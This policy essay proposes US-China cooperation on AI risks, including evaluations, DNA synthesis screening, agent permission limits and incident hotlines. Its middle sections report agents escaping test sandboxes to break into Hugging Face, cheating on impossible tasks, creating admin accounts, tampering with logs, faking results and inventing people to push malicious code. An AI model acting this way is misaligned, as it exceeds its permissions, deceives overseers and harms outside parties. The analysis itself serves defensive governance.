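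Some Chinese developers accept the point, including Z.ai, which makes the open-weight GLM models and wrote a framework with Concordia AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-equipped attacker could make it do after retraining. It recommends a lower danger threshold than for a closed model, because the developer can't monitor users or withdraw access once the weights are released. It also cites research in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

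Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to give longer-lasting protection. A model that never learned something can't be made to recall it, and Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtered models resisted hostile retraining far better and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information, for instance by letting the model search the web. Researchers also don't yet know exactly which texts produce which abilities.

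Developers can also delay releasing the weights. Z.ai cited risks of misuse and first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This was a voluntary example of the kind of pre-release testing that Bessent wants to discuss, though such testing can't protect anyone from flaws the partners miss.

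The framework would also have developers compare each new model with what people can already get elsewhere. If an equally capable model is freely available, one more adds little danger. Developers can abuse that argument by each pointing to the last release, and many small increases in risk may add up to a large one, so Tse and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the cumulative trend. American and Chinese evaluators could do such a review together using only published models. They could build on the work of Concordia AI, which already tracks biological risk in models from 15 developers in both countries and elsewhere, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

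When governments exchange refusal rates for open-weight models, they should accompany each rate with a second result, obtained after testers have tried to remove the model's safeguards. The testers should report in broad terms how much effort this took, without disclosing the method.

### What to exchange and what to withhold

The United States and China can safely exchange definitions of thresholds, most of which are already public. They can also share trial designs, including how to recruit participants, choose harmless tasks and decide what counts as success. Overall refusal rates show how strict a model is without revealing how to get around its refusals. Developers can also describe their safeguards in general terms, for example whether they filter training data, who qualifies as a verified scientist, and how they handle a user who keeps asking dangerous questions.

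Neither government should share its test questions, model answers or grading keys with the other. The keys are often the most dangerous of the three, because they contain the correct answer in an expert's words. The governments should also withhold details about particular pathogens, intelligence about people or groups who might attempt an attack, and lists of the texts they remove from training data, since those lists would show an attacker what to read.

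Some results that look harmless also need care, because a table of scores by subject could show an attacker which model to ask about which problem. Evaluators should therefore combine subjects into one score, or report only whether a model is above or below an agreed level. They should also consider all their earlier releases, since two summaries may reveal more together than separately. Biologists who did not write the test should have the power to block any release, because test writers tend to underestimate how much their questions give away.

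Chinese law also limits joint work. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing’s Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data* describes strict rules that have kept human genetic samples and sequencing data in China for more than 25 years. Proposed changes would require researchers to deposit data in a state-run gene bank before disclosing it abroad. Joint work should therefore not depend on moving samples or genetic data. The two countries can share definitions and refusal rates without doing so.

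Dangerous information is most likely to leak gradually. A Chinese evaluator might reasonably ask why her model scored badly, and her American counterpart might offer one example to be helpful. The delegations should agree beforehand that nobody will bring test questions into the room, and that either chair may end a discussion that moves from how often a model failed to what it was asked.

### A neutral holder for private questions

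If the two countries withhold their questions, neither can check whether the other's test is sound. A neutral body could partly solve this by holding a sealed set of questions from each country. Its specialists would remove faulty or excessively dangerous questions, run the rest on the chosen models, grade the answers and give both governments only the scores. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure infrastructure for evaluations among its research topics, so a proposal for such a body could draw on work that scientists already want to do.

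This would work best for open-weight models, which the body could run on its own computers without an internet connection. Their developers would never see the questions, so the first trial should use open-weight models from both countries.

Grading also raises a question of trust, because human experts are scarce and each country may distrust the other's AI judge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading by a jury of three models, two Chinese (Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2) and one American (GPT-OSS-120B). All three are open-weight, so either country could repeat the grading. But the models being compared included all three judges and newer relatives of the two Chinese ones. A neutral body should exclude judges from the same family as the model they grade. The report also found that some models printed a dollar sign in their answers, which made the grading software treat clear answers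 as missing. A government that saw only the final score would not learn of such a fault.

Each side could guard against errors by adding some harmless questions with known answers. If the body reported an impossible score on those questions, its other results would be suspect too. The body should also limit how often a developer may submit new versions of a model, because a developer that saw the score after every small change could gradually work out what the test rewards.

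The most serious drawback is that such a body would hold a collection of dangerous questions that both intelligence services and terrorists would like to steal. It would need laboratory-grade secrecy before it had proved useful. The two countries could first try the arrangement with questions about harmless biology, because they won't agree on who may hold the dangerous questions if they can't agree on who may hold these.

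### Old accusations and Covid-19

Biology may be where the two governments trust each other least. China accused the United States of germ warfare during the Korean War, and the US State Department has long questioned whether China fully ended an old biological weapons program. Both countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, but the treaty has no inspectors, and the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001. The White House blames a laboratory in Wuhan for Covid-19, while Beijing has suggested the virus may have appeared earlier in the United States.

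This history is a strong argument against any exchange that depends on laboratory visits, pathogen samples or one side's word about its own research. It is a much weaker argument against exchanging the wording of a threshold, because neither side has to take that on trust. In 2021, during the quarrel, Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security worked with an international network of science academies to complete the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists. The two governments can likewise discuss AI without first settling who was to blame for the pandemic.

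The United States and China should keep the origin of Covid-19 off the agenda and limit their talks on biological risk to misuse by people outside government. If either delegation used the first session to demand answers about the Wuhan laboratory or American military research, the talks would probably end.

### Screening orders for DNA

Some protection doesn't depend on AI models. Scientists often order custom-made DNA from specialized companies, and a person who wanted to turn a model's advice into a dangerous organism might have to do the same. In **synthesis screening**, the company compares the ordered sequence with known hazards and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. Screening works the same way whether the customer used an American model, a Chinese model with its safeguards removed, or a textbook. The two countries can therefore cooperate on it without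 giving anyone access to a model.

The American rules are incomplete. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and a 2024 framework required federally funded life sciences researchers to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework. ASPR's page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, says it will be updated when the new version is available. A bipartisan bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every company that sells to American customers to screen orders, according to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. California is considering similar state requirements, according to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

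China's 2021 Biosecurity Law covers biotechnology research in general, but no published national rule appears to require every DNA company to screen its orders. In *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, presented at a webinar in October 2025, Zhang (2025) described a survey of the Chinese industry and screening tools that his team at Tianjin University had worked on. By his figures, the Chinese market was about an eighth of the world total in 2023. Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025) argue in *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening* that fixed lists of dangerous organisms are no longer enough, because people can increasingly make new genes and microbes that fit no category.

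Rules in the two countries would still leave gaps elsewhere. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. If the United States and China adopted the same minimum screening standard, companies elsewhere that wanted American or Chinese customers would have a reason to follow it. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that the treaty already obliges its members to adopt screening. Few governments seem to read it that way, but the argument would let Washington and Beijing present a common rule as a way to meet an existing treaty obligation.

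A shared minimum standard could require companies to check both the sequence and the customer, and to keep records. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* says records would let investigators trace a threat that had escaped the first check, including one made from several orders that looked harmless separately. The two governments wouldn't need to exchange customers' names or a full list of forbidden sequences, since such a list could help someone evade the checks.

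Screening isn't foolproof either. SecureBio warns that AI models are getting better at helping people evade it, so companies have to keep testing their systems. Each government could send disguised test orders to companies in its own country and tell the other what share the companies caught. It should not send them to companies in the other country without permission, because a test order would look exactly like an attack. If either side reported year after year that its companies had caught every test order, the other should ask who wrote the tests, since they may have been too easy.

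## Limiting what AI agents are permitted to do

Like DNA screening, limits on AI agents work regardless of which model is involved, because they control what an agent can reach and change. A **permission** is a right to read, change or reach a particular resource, such as a folder, database or website. Under the rule of **least privilege**, an agent gets only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them.

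Companies have applied this rule to employees and ordinary software for decades. Agents are harder to restrict because they choose their own next step, so nobody can list in advance everything they will try. Two incidents in July 2026, at OpenAI and at Britain's AI Security Institute, showed that even professional testers had given their agents too much access.

### How to manage an agent's permissions

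Suppose a company wants an agent to repair faults in its payroll program. It should first give the agent its own account, which no person or other agent uses. If ten agents share an account and one deletes a file, the company can't tell from the records which one did it. The company should then link the account to a named employee who answers for what the agent does. If she changes jobs, the agent should stop until someone else takes responsibility for it.

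A company can start an agent with no permissions and add only those its task requires. An agent working on a program, for example, needs the program's code but not employees' salary records. A malicious instruction hidden in a file may be enough for an attacker to take over the agent, so it helps to ask what the attacker could then do.

To use its permissions, the agent needs a credential, a digital key that proves its identity. Credentials should expire soon after the task is due to finish, because a thief can use a one-hour key for an hour at most, while a forgotten key with no expiry date may work for years. A separate program can also hold the key and attach it to approved requests, so the agent never sees it and can't pass it on.

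The company also has to restrict the agent's network access. It can run the agent in a sandbox that blocks all connections to outside systems except the few the task needs. Whoever chooses those connections should also check what each permitted service can reach, because an agent with no direct internet access may still reach the internet through an internal service that has it.

An agent should get a person's approval before taking some actions, mainly those that are hard to undo, affect people outside the company or would give the agent more permissions. The company should log every action somewhere the agent has no write access. It shouldn't rely on the agent's own summary instead, because the summary may be wrong or dishonest.

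Finally, the company needs a single command that cancels the agent's credentials, cuts its connections and stops every running copy, including any helpers it has started. The company should practice using it and measure how long the last copy keeps running after the command.

The table shows how these rules might apply to the payroll agent.

| | Without asking | With a person's approval | Never |
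|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The program's code, its tests and the error report | Code from other programs that the repair depends on | Pay records, passwords, other agents' files |
| Change | A private copy of the code | The tests, and the code that the company actually uses | The logs and its own permissions |
| Contact | An internal store of approved software | One named website, for one task | Anyone else, including other agents |

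If the program pays overtime twice, the agent can find the fault, correct it in the private copy and run the tests without approval. It needs approval to change the tests because it could otherwise delete the failing test instead of fixing the fault. When it asks to install the correction, the responsible employee sees the changed lines and the test results. Her approval should cover only that version. A separate system then installs it, so the agent never has credentials for the live payroll system.

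### The cost of human approval

If an AI agent takes 1,000 actions a day and needs approval for 2% of them, an employee has 20 actions to review. At 20%, there are 200. If each review takes five minutes, 20 reviews take an hour and 40 minutes, and 200 take more than two full working days. One person who tried to do all 200 in eight hours would have less than two and a half minutes for each.

*AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), warns of a "crisis of review", in which the responsible person either becomes a bottleneck or approves everything without looking. It suggests having a person approve a precise description of safe behavior once, before the agent acts, and requiring the agent to supply evidence that each action complies with it. This suits routine work like code repair better than open-ended research, where nobody can describe all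 the safe actions in advance.

Another option is to have a second AI model review requests first. OpenAI sells a coding product with such a reviewer, which can block a risky action or refer it to the user. If the reviewer settled 90% of the 200 requests, a person would again have only 20 to read, but nobody would see the dangerous requests that the reviewer had wrongly allowed. ITU reports the view that agents can't be trusted to review each other at all. That seems too strict for a reviewer that can only block requests, but it is a good reason not to let an AI reviewer approve the most serious actions alone.

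### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability by asking agents to exploit software flaws. In July 2026 it ran one such test, ExploitGym, in sandboxes without direct internet access and with the usual safety filters switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Most of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

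OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another American AI safety group, to investigate. The three spent six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

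The agents were mainly trying to cheat. Many had impossible tasks, and they had found a way to work out the expected answers without doing the work. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they assumed it would check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. Some agents noted that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but continued because it might help.

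OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators said any removals important to their conclusions were disclosed. The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so their counts are approximate. They did not check OpenAI's separate technical report.

The restriction on internet access failed because it applied to the agents but not to an internal service they could use to install software, which could reach the internet. OpenAI had also given many of the agents the same credential for that service. Wijk and colleagues note that agents could leave messages there with only the minimal permissions needed to install software. Even a minimal permission can therefore be too broad if the service doesn't keep its users separate.

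The agents also found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet, all of which allowed changes to the users' accounts. The credentials would have been useless if they had expired.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alarm led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work and closed some of the routes. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

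Revoking the agents' access took days. OpenAI began stopping the tests after an alert on 19 July. Early on 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created for themselves. Canceling the original credentials might not have removed these accounts. By 23 July the company reported that it had shut down all work with this family of models, but six days later it found another version and shut that down too.

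Agents had less success tampering with the logs. In his own summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents altered some logs they could reach, but that the investigators saw no successful change to the original records behind the transcripts. Agents also faked the results of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small, obvious trials. If they had been able to rewrite the original records, the investigators might never have learned how the attack began.

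### Whether a Chinese model helped contain the attack

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, wrote that an open-source Chinese model from Z.ai had helped contain the escaped agent, and took this as a sign that international cooperation is important. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had used the model to detect the attack and understand its scope. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, likewise wrote that the company had used it to "detect and respond".

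According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring system, which uses an unnamed language model, flagged the intrusion. Staff then tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because of the real attack code in them. The staff switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The company later said, in an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that GLM-5.2 also helped decode most of the instructions that the agents had disguised.

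Hugging Face closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It lists these containment measures separately and doesn't credit GLM-5.2 with any of them. The broader claim may come from OpenAI (2026), whose first notice mentioned containment and forensic work together when describing Hugging Face's use of open-source models.

GLM-5.2 therefore helped investigate the attack, but Hugging Face's account does not show that the model detected or stopped the agents. Xiao's version is exaggerated but has some basis, because the model's analysis identified which credentials the agents had touched, and this probably helped the staff decide what to replace.

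The case is weak evidence for cooperation between the two countries, however, because Hugging Face needed no help from Z.ai or the Chinese government to run a model with public weights. It better supports Sherman's argument that banning Chinese models could deprive American companies of useful defensive tools. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten long hacking tasks. Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that wouldn't refuse, although the same trait is dangerous when attackers use the model.

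### The British institute's 122 test runs

Later that month, agents misbehaved at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), although none had escaped. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models, carried out to compare two simulated computer networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations.

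Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent's attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

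The failure came from open internet access, which the institute had deliberately granted, partly so that agents could download tools. It had also switched off the filters against hacking. The same internet access let agents create accounts and write to strangers. Restricting them to a list of approved download sites would have prevented much of this, but it would have made the test less realistic, because a human attacker can use the whole internet. The institute now requires its testers to justify internet access each time, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test.

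The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July, about three days after the behavior began. Its task was much easier than OpenAI's, because it had one evaluation to stop and no intruders in its own systems.

Tasks that were or seemed impossible contributed to both incidents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. In some of the British runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. Evaluators can reduce the pressure to break rules by checking that each task has a permitted solution and giving the agent a way to report that it is stuck. These steps wouldn't have prevented every violation, since some agents in the British runs broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

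### Chinese and American work on agent standards

Both countries were working on agent permissions before July. According to ITU, the Chinese industry ministry's technical committee on AI started a project in 2025 to write general security requirements for agents. CAICT, the think tank inside the same ministry, built a Trusted Agent Testbed, which checks whether agents follow communication protocols, how well they perform and work together, and how secure they are.

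China has also responded to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and connect to their email and files. Many of its users have no security department to tell them which permissions are dangerous. In February 2026 the industry ministry warned that badly configured copies could expose users to attacks and data leaks. It advised organizations to find out which copies outsiders could reach and to strengthen identity checks and access controls. By May, China had updated its AI rules to deal with OpenClaw, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

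American work has concentrated on identity. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked for comments on a paper about how existing identity standards and access controls should apply to AI agents. The law firm Pillsbury says the work may lead to a demonstration project and is not binding, although such documents often influence regulators and government buyers. In January 2026, CAISI separately asked the public how to make agents secure.

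| Work | Responsible body | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| General security requirements for agents | China's industry ministry | Project started by 2025 |
| Trusted Agent Testbed | CAICT | Built by 2025 |
| OpenClaw guidance | China's industry ministry | Warning in February 2026; broader AI rules updated by May |
| Agent identity and authorization | NIST | Comments due by 2 April 2026; demonstration project possible |
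| Agent security | CAISI | Public consultation opened in January 2026 |

Several of these stages predate the July incidents, so a first meeting could begin with each side presenting its current drafts. The Chinese side could also explain how the ministry's project relates to the mandatory national standard for agents that China has begun drafting. The two countries' work fits together fairly well. NIST is asking how an agent proves its identity and permissions, while CAICT has a place to test whether agents behave as they should. Each side would have something to offer, which would satisfy Chinese scholars who insist on reciprocity.

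### What the two countries could agree on

The easiest thing to agree on is a scale of permission levels, so that both sides mean the same thing by a "high-risk" agent. It might have four levels:

1. The agent works only inside a sandbox.
2. It can read internal data and make changes that are easy to undo.
3. It can change live systems or contact outsiders, with approval for serious actions.
4. It can take irreversible actions or operate critical infrastructure, with approval from two people.

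The payroll agent would be at level 2 most of the time and would need level 3 to contact an outside website. In both July incidents, agents that were supposed to work on a limited test acted at level 3 or above. Those tests had fewer safeguards than the public versions of the agents have, so the scale should cover tests inside laboratories as well as released products.

The two countries could also require agents to identify themselves when they enter foreign systems. An American company's agent connecting to a Chinese website would state that it is an agent, which company operates it and where to send complaints. Search engine crawlers already identify themselves to websites in a similar way. Because anyone can give a false name, the operator would sign each request with a secret key, and the website would check the signature against a public key the operator has published. The ITU lists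 identity spoofing among the risks when agents work together, and signatures would make spoofing much harder.

The label should name the operator but not the user, because otherwise either government could use it to monitor what foreigners do online. The operator would keep the record that connects an agent to a responsible person, and requests for it would go through normal legal channels. The label can identify an agent only if the agent uses its approved connection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went through other people's accounts and services, so they would probably have arrived without a label.

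A minimum standard for logs would have been more useful in that case. OpenAI linked its investigation to Hugging Face's by comparing records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among its agents' files, and the same outside account appeared in both investigations. Two companies in different countries could do the same if both recorded the time, the agent's identity, the permission it used, the system it contacted and any approval. Each company would keep its logs in its own country. Whether and when to tell the other government about an incident is a separate question.

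Both countries also need better sandbox tests. In a simple test that needs no AI, a program inside the sandbox tries to contact a list of forbidden addresses, including a harmless server that the testers have set up outside it. Every attempt should fail and set off an alarm. The testers then order a shutdown and measure the time until the last process stops. In a harder version, a capable agent does the same job as the program. Each side would test its own sandboxes, share the list of checks and say whether it passed.

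| Agreement | What it reveals | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Permission levels | How each side classifies risk | The two sides put the same invented agent at different levels |
| Agent identification | Which company operates an agent | Websites keep tracing unlabeled traffic to companies that promised to label it |
| Minimum logs | What each side records, but not the records | A company can't say which of its agents took an action |
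| Sandbox tests | The checks and whether a sandbox passed | A sandbox that passed every check later lets an agent out |

None of this requires disclosing model weights, training methods or a model's answers. A rule against changing logs is the same for weak and strong models, so agreeing on one doesn't reveal how capable either side's models are. Some details still could. For example, if a laboratory reported how many hours its best agent needed to break out of a sandbox, a rival could estimate the agent's hacking ability. The two sides also should not share how agents got out, at least until everyone who uses the affected software has fixed it.

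### Operators who don't apply the rules

Limits on an agent's permissions restrain only the operators who apply them. A criminal can download an open-weight model, give it every permission on his computer and leave off the label. An agreement between the two governments on good practice would do little to stop this.

But an agent also needs access to its target, and the target's owner decides what outsiders may do there. Expiring credentials and separate accounts protect a hospital from any agent, wherever it comes from and whoever runs it. The British case shows that a maintainer who checks a proposed change can stop an agent whose operator had barely restricted it. American and Chinese guidance should therefore tell organizations how to protect their own systems from agents and how to control the agents they run.

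The objection also matters less for the most capable models, because at first only a few organizations have them, and both governments know which organizations these are. OpenAI's agents were dangerous partly because they used an unreleased model and enormous computing power. The governments therefore have some time to make strict permissions normal among leading developers, but perhaps not much, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

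### Agents that get around their limits

The harder problem is that a capable agent may defeat the controls. Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent more escapes. OpenAI also warns in its technical report against assuming any single control is fully reliable.

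OpenAI's answer is to use several independent controls. Suppose that an escape attempt has to pass three, and that each stops 90% of attempts. If the controls fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. That sounds safe, but if 1,200 agents each try once, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

or about 70%. A fourth control of the same quality would lower it to about 11%. If all four depend on the same internal service, however, an agent that takes over the service may defeat them together. Agents can also try many times and tell each other what worked, as they did in July, so the true chance could be much higher than this calculation suggests.

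Operators therefore also need to notice an escape quickly and end it. OpenAI is extending its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Its staff had already dismissed one real alarm in June, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the additional alarms.

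Training and instructions can also make agents less likely to try to escape their restrictions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products. Evaluators can't use those safeguards when they measure a model's full ability.

The safest way to test a new model's hacking ability with its filters off is on a machine with no connection to any other system, including internal services. Evaluators would have to install the necessary tools beforehand, and the tests would be somewhat less realistic. The United States and China could reasonably agree to make this the default and to require a named person to justify each added connection.

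## Warning each other of AI incidents

Strict permissions won't stop every agent from getting into computers in the other country, and the people who find one there can't easily tell whether a rival government sent it. According to The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

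*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) proposed a special line for such cases more than two years before the September agreement. Bessent said on 10 November that the planned channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Sputnik, Russia's state news agency. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still left out the details, including what either side should do after an alert.

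By early December the channel's status was unclear, and Bessent and He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting about it in Shenzhen, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Most of the channel's design is therefore still undecided.

### From detection to reply

If an American developer's coding agent got into a server at a Chinese provincial transport office, a warning would have to go through five steps. Neither government has proposed time limits, so those given here are only examples.

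1. **The developer detects the event**, for instance because its logs show the agent connecting to an address outside its task.
2. **The developer reports it to the US government** within 24 hours.
3. **Officials compare it with an agreed threshold** within six hours. They need engineers for this, because a log entry may look like a break-in when the agent only opened a public page.
4. **A named American office sends a notice** within an hour.
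5. **A named Chinese office acknowledges the notice** within an hour and sends a first reply within a day.

With these limits, Beijing would get the warning at most 31 hours after the developer discovers the incident. The acknowledgement and the reply are separate because a duty officer can confirm that a message has arrived long before anyone knows what it means.

Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that the channel would probably need its own technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. In the United States, CAISI has suitable engineers and could assess the incident. The State Department's 24-hour center, which already exchanges arms control notices with Russia, could then send the message. In China, the obvious candidate is CNCERT, a cyber emergency team that works under the internet regulator and already deals with foreign counterparts.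 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua expects several departments would have to coordinate, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026).

Trade negotiators should not run the channel day to day. The officials who handle tariffs are also in charge of the AI dialogue, and if they ran the channel too, a warning could go unread during a dispute over chips.

The two countries also need to be able to ask questions through the channel, because the victim may find the agent before its developer does. Hugging Face was dealing with its break-in before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible. A Chinese office that finds an unknown agent should be able to send the agent's address and ask whether any American developer recognizes it.

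### Which incidents should trigger a notice

Triolo, Kyle Chan and Melanie Sisson told a VOA journalist what they would count as an incident. They were not drafting a rule, but applying their answers literally to the same five cases shows what a rule would have to settle.

| Case | Triolo: unauthorized access | Chan: serious harm | Sisson: research accident or attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test agent reads private files on a foreign government website | Yes | No | Yes |
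| An agent sits in a foreign power company's network but has changed nothing | Yes | Not yet | Yes, once someone knows why it is there |
| A hospital's own agent deletes patient records by mistake | No | Yes | No |
| Criminals follow a chatbot's advice and empty bank accounts abroad | No | Yes, if the losses are large | Yes |
| A model in a laboratory hides its abilities from testers | No | No | Yes |

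Triolo's trigger is the easiest to apply because logs usually record whether an agent entered a system, so nobody has to estimate damage or guess at motives. But it would produce many trivial notices, and it would not cover harm done by agents that had permission to be in the system.

Chan's trigger would keep the number of notices small, but officials often learn how bad the harm is only when it is too late to prevent it. A warning about the agent in the power company would be most useful before the power goes out.

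Sisson's categories are the broadest, although they leave out accidents with products already on sale. They also depend on motive, which the recipient most wants to know but the sender may not know yet. Motive would therefore work better as a question on the notice than as a condition for sending one.

Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Washington's proposal covered incidents that threaten national security. The news site Arab 48 reported that Bessent named uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups among the risks the two sides had discussed. "National security" is a poor threshold by itself because each government decides what threatens it, so an official who doesn't want to report an incident can always decide that it poses no such threat.

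The best rule would probably combine Triolo's trigger with Chan's. A government would send an urgent notice in any of these cases:

- An agent from its country has entered a government or critical infrastructure system in the other country without permission.
- An agent from its country is still active without permission in any system there.
- An AI incident has caused serious harm that could spread across the border.

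Lesser intrusions could go on a monthly list, grouped by cause, so that one faulty test doesn't produce 19 separate alarms. Sisson said that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or something similarly critical, communication should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

Some Chinese experts want this kind of precision too. Zhou Bo, Sun's colleague, called for clear conditions for making contact. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that the two countries should align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which incidents they must report.

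### Selective sharing as a way to begin

Under Chan's "selective sharing", the governments could start with publicly known incidents and add to the arrangement as they go, without first negotiating exactly what each side must disclose, according to China Daily.

At a first meeting, an American official could go through the published reports on the Hugging Face break-in and say when her government heard of it and when she would have told Beijing. Her Chinese counterpart could do the same with an incident in China. Both would find out whether their forms, translations and contact lists work, without giving away any secrets.

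Discussing incidents that are already public doesn't show whether a government will admit to an embarrassing one that the other side hasn't heard about. The exchange could also become one-sided, since most of the agent incidents that made news in 2026 happened at American companies or in Britain. Each side could agree to bring at least one incident of its own to every meeting. If the Chinese delegation brings only American cases a second time, the arrangement is not working.

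Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped the November session would produce a way to communicate about incidents that are still developing and may cross borders. The two countries can't do that with public information, so selective sharing is useful mainly as practice. Chan thinks the talks must be official because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top".

### A minimum notice

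A first notice should fit on one page. The table shows how an official might fill it in for the transport office.

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| When did it happen? | Began 3 March, 14:20 UTC. The developer found it on 5 March, 09:00 UTC. |
| Which systems are affected? | One server at a provincial transport office, with its internet address |
| Is it still going on? | The agent stopped on 5 March, 09:40 UTC. One stolen password may still work. |
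| Did anyone intend it? | No, as far as the developer knows. The agent was doing a coding task. |
| What has the sender done? | The developer stopped every copy of the agent and saved the logs. It asks the office to cancel the password. |
| Who can answer questions? | Duty officer's name, telephone number and secure email. Next update within 24 hours. |

"Unknown" has to be an acceptable answer, especially on whether the incident was intentional. An official who must choose between yes and no will either guess or wait, and a wrong guess would also make the next notice less credible.

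The form has no fields for model weights or training details because they wouldn't help the recipient. Staff at the transport office have to find the agent's traces, shut it out and decide whether they were under attack. They cancel a stolen password the same way whichever model stole it, so the sender can usually leave out the model's name too.

How the agent got in is more sensitive. If it used a flaw in common software, the transport office needs enough detail to fix the flaw, but a full description would help attackers break into other systems. The notice can name the affected program and leave the rest to the software's maker. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in times of tension, but that whether it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They should at least agree on who may read a notice and promise not to use one for propaganda.

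### The Medicare case

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. This happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to OpenAI's account in EconoTimes. The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. The harm seems to have been slight, but the warning took 12 weeks to arrive.

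| Date | What happened | Days since the event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent reaches non-public files | 0 |
| August | OpenAI learns of it | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government | 84 |

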